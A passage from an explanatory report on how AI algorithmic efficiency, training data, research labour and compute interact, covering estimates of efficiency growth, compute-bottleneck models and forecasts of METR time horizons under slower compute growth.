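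The frontier figures are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. The measured growth from 7.9-fold to 29-fold is much better evidence, and is enough to show that this innovation doesn't save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

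A rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the old algorithm used for comparison. For example, a developer might train the same type of model every year with more compute and no new ideas. If the model is a "mixture of experts" transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token, its efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

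### Algorithms that wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why scale matters. The usual assumption is

C = A × T,

where better algorithms always raise capability in proportion. As an extreme alternative they propose

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Here an algorithm helps only up to the point where there is enough compute to use it.

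Suppose A and T both start at 10, in arbitrary units, and researchers then find algorithms ten times as good. If the second formula were true, an analyst who divided capability by compute would get the residual in the last column.

| Stage | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Better algorithms | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
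| Compute doubles | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Compute catches up | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Compute doubles again | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100 |

Under the second formula, the new algorithms do not raise capability at first. Doubling compute then quadruples capability, because it also unlocks part of the improvement that researchers have already made. Once compute has unlocked all of that improvement, another doubling only doubles capability, and further gains from algorithms require new discoveries.

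The residual stays at 10 when researchers make their discovery, then rises tenfold afterwards, when they discover nothing. An analyst would mistake the effect of buying more chips for steady algorithmic progress. Forecasts would also be wrong. If compute stopped growing at 10, capability would keep rising under the first formula for as long as algorithms improved, but would stay at 100 (T²) under the second.

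The formulas also give different elasticities. With A × T, a 1 percent increase in either input raises capability by 1 percent. With the second formula, when algorithms are ahead of compute, a 1 percent increase in compute raises capability by 2 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms does not raise it at all. Cunningham and colleagues use the slope of ECI against compute, 6.5, as the elasticity for both compute and algorithms, which is valid only if the two inputs have equal effects.

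Real algorithms lie between the formulas. The transformer needed less compute than the LSTM even in the small experiments, so part of the gain was available immediately. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past algorithms helped most at large scale because developers expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. We can't tell from historical data how well this shift would work, because compute for leading models has grown throughout the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) lists how far algorithms could advance with total compute held constant among the questions that ultimately matter.

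Gundlach and colleagues argue that such methods can be hard to find because an algorithm that works well at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Developers short of compute could therefore miss their best ideas.

### Why later estimates differ

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, collected later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and added his own. One of those he collected was by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who measured how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls. Scher's median measurement was a 16-fold fall per year, and his overall estimate was 20-fold.

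| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, loss on text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training, catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
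| Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two intervals are 80 percent intervals, and the others are 95 percent. The 2024 study's interval is wider than the published one because Ho recalculated it with updated data. Cunningham and colleagues report the second estimate as 3.5-fold and say it covers the whole process of building a model.

Estimates differ partly because they measure performance differently. Loss on Wikipedia text barely reflects improvements in mathematics or coding, which do raise benchmark scores. Developers can also train specifically for benchmarks, which would make estimates based on benchmark scores too high. Ho thinks this justifies only a little extra scepticism, because some of the gains do carry over to other tasks.

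Catch-up estimates like Scher's fix a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. They need few assumptions, but they usually rely on a handful of models, and comparing a single pair can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

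Distillation makes catching up look easier still. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A follower can use this method to match a leader with little compute, but it doesn't let the leader reach a new level of capability with the same compute. High catch-up rates therefore reflect how soon rivals can copy a model more than how fast the best models improve.

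Estimates of algorithmic progress can vary widely even within a single study. In their benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues got 6-fold a year with their main method, 20-fold with a simpler regression and about 10-fold by directly comparing models. The direct comparisons ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the study had too few models to test whether progress depends on scale.

Developers also publish little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which leaves another gap in the evidence. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. Ho's 10-fold yearly figure for all training is a judgement that allows for such gains, and he expects it to change. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year for models near the frontier, but it is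 too weak to choose between 3-fold and 10-fold.

### Better algorithms or better data

If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Ho doubts that algorithms alone explain such a large gain, since the two models are not very different in design. Scale-dependent gains could explain part of it, and better training data much of the rest.

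Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training method but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on more data, including a lot of synthetic text (text written by AI models), such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to benchmark tasks. He also points to the training data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion.

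Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field and doesn't present detailed evidence. He proposes a simple test: train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, used up to 10^19 operations per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. With both together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap, much as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

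This is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on these tests, but the result may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Many advances in model design mainly prevented large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. The result also depends on the choice of tests. A dataset rich in scientific papers and computer code did worse than ordinary web text, probably because the benchmarks mostly contain ordinary English prose.

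Data and algorithms are also hard to separate. One of the 2025 datasets came from training a classifier, which is itself an algorithm, to predict which text would improve a model. Synthetic data comes from models that better algorithms helped to produce. Millidge acknowledges a similar overlap in reinforcement learning, which began to work well partly because better data had produced models that succeeded often enough to learn from their attempts. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can't separate the two either, since cleaner text and more efficient use of the same text both increase D_eff. Because A is the inverse of the compute needed for a given performance, it includes improvements in both data and algorithms.

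The distinction still matters for forecasts. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that need scale. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by filtering it again. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or material written by experts, the two sources that could keep data improving once those gains run out.

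## Researchers and experiments: how algorithmic progress is produced

Better algorithms and data come from research, so a model of AI progress needs a production function for research as well. Most modellers use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency (in Jones's work it was the productivity of an economy), R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Modellers usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as A rises and researchers use up the easier ideas.

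*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the law to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. With these values, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by 31 percent. Each doubling of the program's efficiency slows progress by 28 percent if effort stays the same.

For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. For Stockfish it is about 0.82, so a permanent 1 percent increase in effort eventually makes A about 0.82 percent higher than it would have been. Whenever β is above zero, ideas get harder to find and constant research effort produces slower and slower growth, even if the return is above 1. The size of the return strongly affects whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up their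 own progress.

### Estimates of the return to research

The quickest way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. Productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent, which gives a return of 0.27.

This shortcut works only if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the effort behind it by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives 2.4, about three times the estimate from the fitted law. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for such jumps.

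A more basic problem with the data for the American economy is that productivity and research effort rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent years for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. For Stockfish, they measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day and found a statistically significant effect. But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas would be causing the effort.

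For four other kinds of software, they had only one figure for progress over the whole period. They started with a range of possible returns from 0.03 to 37.5, then narrowed it using that figure and the growth in the number of authors publishing in the field.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
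| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solving logic problems (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The ranges rest on the assumptions that the law is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort, and neither can be tested with a single figure per field. Some of the figures are very rough. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic problems was inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

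Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses these estimates to guess the return for AI as a whole. It defines the return slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The two definitions agree if effort has grown exponentially for a long time.

Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median efficiency of algorithms grew by 28 percent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent, which suggests a return of 4. Forethought then allowed for gains that studies of training efficiency miss, such as improvements after training and new capabilities, each of which might double the estimate. Its best guess for AI software was a return of about 1 to 4. For comparison, it cited an earlier estimate of about 5 for the graphics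 chips used in AI.

The case for a return above 1 is suggestive but weak. The range for computer vision, the measured field closest to current AI, extends below 1. The upward adjustments are judgements, and all the estimates based on headcount leave out the growth in compute for experiments.

### How laboratories spend research compute

Experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies buy for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for models it released or announced. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

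The total depends partly on an accounting assumption. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the 2024 cost of research compute at $2 billion. Epoch AI combined training and research compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

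Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the models the companies had released. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on the cost of one video model, which could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share would be about 12 percent.

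A company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so the data from three companies is weak evidence either way. The figures also measure spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of arithmetic operations than of spending.

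Later figures show higher spending but do not separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. It also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025.

### Combining researchers and experiments

If both researchers and experiments matter, research effort has to combine them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the constant elasticity of substitution function, which economists also use to combine labour and machines:

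R = [s × E^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

E is experiment compute, L is researchers' labour, s is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^s × L^(1−s).

Suppose the weights are equal (s = 0.5) and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so research effort is also 1. It then increases its labour 100-fold without buying more compute.

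- If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2.
- If σ is 1, effort rises to √100, or 10.
- If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

The gap widens as the laboratory adds more labour:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
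| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. People call this ceiling a compute bottleneck. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, although extra labour still brings diminishing returns.

The formula also shows that a study can overestimate the return to research if it measures effort by the number of researchers alone. If the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year, experiment compute by 60 percent and algorithmic efficiency by 40 percent, dividing 40 by 20 gives a return of 2. But if σ is 1 and the weights are equal, research effort grows by about 40 percent a year, so the true return to research is about 1. If compute then stopped growing, the return to adding researchers alone would be about 0.5, a quarter of the original estimate.

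Forethought makes this kind of correction, lowering its best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays constant. The size of the correction is a judgement, and the example shows that it could be too small if compute grew much faster than staff.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to find σ from the choices laboratories made as prices changed. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

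ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, measures how much a laboratory changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 0.5 will use about 1.4 times as much. We can therefore estimate σ as the slope of the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute.

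They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Employee counts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each laboratory was probably using.

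Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models. Since the gain from a method can change with scale, researchers may need to test it at close to full size. Progress then depends on how many experiments of that size a laboratory can run. They therefore replace E in the formula with x × E/T, where T is the training compute of the laboratory's released models and x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is just as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000.

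Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as one would expect if they could not replace them with researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

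Whitfill and Wu then repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, using raw compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in one case, where compute prices are calculated differently, the first version gives 0.89, which would make the inputs complements.

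The last row deals with a problem of cause and effect. If researchers became better at using compute, their wages and their use of compute could both rise, even if neither input could replace the other. To avoid this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, which means they used only the changes in relative prices that those wages could predict. This method requires that local wages affect the mix of researchers and compute only through the laboratories' own wage costs. A local AI boom might break that condition, and four laboratories offer few local labour markets to compare. In the second version, local wages also predict relative prices rather weakly.

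The largest weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs.

A wrong ratio would not change the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes E/T at one third, which keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. In effect, the second regression measures how the number of employees changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and it contains no separate information about experiments.

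The same assumption weakens an argument against the first version. Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for training compute completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw compute were the right input. But their figures for research compute are training compute divided by three, so a large change would be unsurprising even if the first version were correct.

We therefore can't tell from these data whether σ is above or below 1, but they show how much the answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments.

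### Would compute hold back a much larger workforce?

The question becomes urgent if AI systems can do the work of researchers, because a laboratory could then increase its research labour far faster than its supply of chips. People who expect a bottleneck often borrow σ from other industries, such as one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that a value close to this, with equal weights, would limit AI software progress to about 6 times its current speed. The other economic estimates he considers give limits between 2 and 100 times.

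Davidson thinks compute would matter less in AI research than the economic estimates suggest. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to develop methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers that think quickly might develop such methods in days or weeks.

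Another difference is that the economic studies count additional workers, not better ones. More capable researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find errors before an experiment runs, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions for existing models.

Better algorithms also let researchers run experiments with less compute. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs use all the compute available. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of these large experiments than before. If experiments of that size were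 essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

This is a good argument against a strict need for full-size experiments, but two things weaken it. The number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for some of the loss. Larger training runs also made some earlier discoveries more useful, as the comparison of transformers and LSTMs showed, so measured progress could have stayed fast even as new discoveries slowed.

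Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He reached this range partly by working backwards from how fast progress could go with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute. After thinking it through and talking to researchers, he found a limit below 10 times the current speed implausible and a limit below 30 times doubtful. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a limit of 32 times.

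He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an acceleration, because the values of σ in his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results already differ at 1,000 times the labour, when research effort rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if it is 0.83.

The limit also depends heavily on the weights, which Davidson keeps equal. If a laboratory minimises its costs, the weight on compute equals compute's share of the research budget at the starting point. A laboratory that spends three times as much on experiment compute as on researchers has a weight of 0.75, and with a σ of 0.83 the limit falls from 32 to about 4. If it instead spends three times as much on researchers as on compute, the weight is 0.25 and the limit rises to about 1,000.

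Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very large software-driven acceleration despite compute bottlenecks. The range is wide because little has been measured. He defines such an acceleration as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no additional hardware.

### An experiment that could settle it

A laboratory could estimate σ directly by randomising staff and compute across teams, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Whitfill and Wu plan trials for this purpose. The ratio of staff to compute would have to vary a lot. With equal weights on the two inputs, quadrupling a team's staff without changing its compute would multiply its research effort by 1.6 if σ is 0.5, by 2 if σ is 1, and by 2.25 if σ is 2. These differences would be hard to detect because research success depends so much on luck.

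Cutting compute would work better, and it needs no extra hiring. If a team had one sixteenth of its usual compute, its research effort would fall to 12 percent of the normal level if σ is 0.5, 25 percent if σ is 1, and 39 percent if σ is 2. Other teams should get a smaller cut, which would mainly measure the weight on compute. A third group should get more of both inputs in the same proportion. Their research effort would rise by that proportion whatever σ is, so their extra progress would measure how much is lost when more people work in parallel (λ).

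The laboratory would measure each team's progress by how much training compute its discoveries save. It would test the discoveries on both small and large models, and tell some teams in advance that their methods will have to work at the larger size. If useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, those teams will make less progress than teams with the same staff and compute that weren't given the larger target. If they make equal progress, Whitfill and Wu's first version of the model is closer to the truth.

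The teams would have to avoid sharing discoveries, and a trial of a few months might miss slower changes in how people work. It would also provide little evidence about the effects of a 1,000-fold increase in labour. To study that, a laboratory could vary the number of AI agents working on a problem while holding the compute for their experiments fixed. The laboratory would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately, because running agents on chips taken from experiments adds labour by reducing experimental compute.

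## A forecast for slower compute growth

Slower growth in compute would leave developers with less compute for training than the trend implies. If researchers need compute to find better algorithms, algorithms would also improve more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much this would delay progress on METR's time horizon.

### From compute to the time horizon

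Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the time horizon, H, depends only on effective compute:

H = F(A × T).

At this stage F can be any smooth function. If η is the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute, then

growth rate of H = η × (growth rate of T + growth rate of A).

For algorithms they use Jones's law, with experiment compute as the only input to research. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute, so

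growth rate of H = η × (growth rate of T + (λ/β) × growth rate of E).

They also assume that a laboratory splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate as the total, which gives

growth rate of H = η × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute.

So far in the argument, η could still change as models improve. But from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute, which the paper estimates from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, also grew at a roughly steady rate. If both rates were constant, η must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. As long as F stays a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

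The paper puts η at about 0.454. Earlier work by Ho and Whitfill on OpenAI gives a return to research (λ/β) of about 0.95. With these values, the horizon would grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. This is reasonably close to OpenAI's data, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

### If compute growth halves

If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold (the paper's estimate from its own data), effective compute grows 14-fold a year. With an η of 0.454, the horizon then doubles every 7 months.

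If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Algorithmic progress slows from 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold a year, because researchers have fewer experiments to learn from. Effective compute then grows 3.7-fold a year, and the horizon doubles every 14 months.

A slowdown that starts later does most harm to distant milestones. In this example, the horizon starts at 2 hours and compute growth halves after 28 months:

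| Horizon | If the trend continues | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 28 months | 28 months | None |
| 64 hours | 35 months | 42 months | 7 months |
| 128 hours | 42 months | 56 months | 14 months |
| 256 hours | 49 months | 70 months | 21 months |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 as fast as in the last projected year. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

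The 50 percent horizon then reaches one week about two years later than the trend implies, and one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80 percent horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend implies. Models reach any given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the progress toward it happens during the years of slow compute growth.

The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative. It rests on one company's spending plans, which can change quickly.

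### The assumptions

The Llama and Qwen models described earlier give the power law some support. Their line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same text, which left the largest ones short of data. When the paper corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation, up from 91 percent.

A curve with diminishing returns fitted better still, at 97 percent. Under that curve, the one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two, because each further doubling of the horizon would need a larger multiple of compute than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore regard their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns diminish, but they don't consider the evidence decisive because it comes from only two model families.

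Including human researchers changes the forecast only slightly. In an appendix, the paper combines labour and experiment compute with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of 0.67 on labour, and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Leaving out AI researchers is a much stronger assumption. The model treats compute as the only input to research, so AI labour cannot speed up algorithmic progress, which rules out acceleration from software alone. The paper acknowledges this and says its forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins.

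If compute grew 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, total research labour would have to grow nearly 7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon on its old trend, as roughly estimated from the appendix formula with the same weights. Hiring people could not increase labour that fast, but adding AI systems doing research might, at least for a while. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, even that growth would eventually stop being enough.

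OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey of OpenAI researchers in which the median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. This suggests that they consider AI labour worth some compute and don't see compute as the only constraint, though a hypothetical question is weak evidence.

### What happened in 2026

The forecast assumed a doubling time of seven months before any slowdown. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for the period since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

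If proportional growth held, compute growth should have sped up as well. If a 196-day doubling time for the horizon goes with 4-fold yearly growth in compute, an 89-day doubling time would require about 22-fold growth. Epoch AI has measured nothing close to that. Its estimates of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 and 2025 imply about 2.4-fold growth in computing power, if each dollar bought 35 percent more in 2025. The horizon rose faster even though the model would have predicted a slowdown.

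Part of the mismatch could come from the horizon's scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025.

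The easy stretch can't explain everything, because the horizon kept growing quickly after models had passed it:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
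| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates, from before it corrected a statistical error in March. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. That pace would still require compute to grow roughly 11-fold a year.

The first reasoning models may explain some of the rest, since a one-time gain can lift the trend for a year or two without changing its long-run rate. AI help with research may also explain some of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026 and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration.

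### The limits of the measurement

METR measures a task's length by hiring skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. To estimate that length precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR without a good upper bound.

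The long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Switching to the larger collection raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57 percent. The switch alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

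Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large hardly affects the proportional relationship, which uses only growth rates, but it would shift a milestone's date by about 8 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, and by about 17 months if it doubles every 14.

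METR's newest results come from longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

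Everyday research looks harder than METR's original tasks too. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period. Extending a curve through these figures puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October, far below METR's figures for models released early in the year. The implied doubling time is about five months, but this is a rough calculation from two task lengths and provides little evidence about horizons at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict.

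### Limits on compute

The effect of a limit on compute depends heavily on whether compute drives the discovery of algorithms. The figures below use the same starting rates as the earlier example and show how long the horizon takes to double in the long run:

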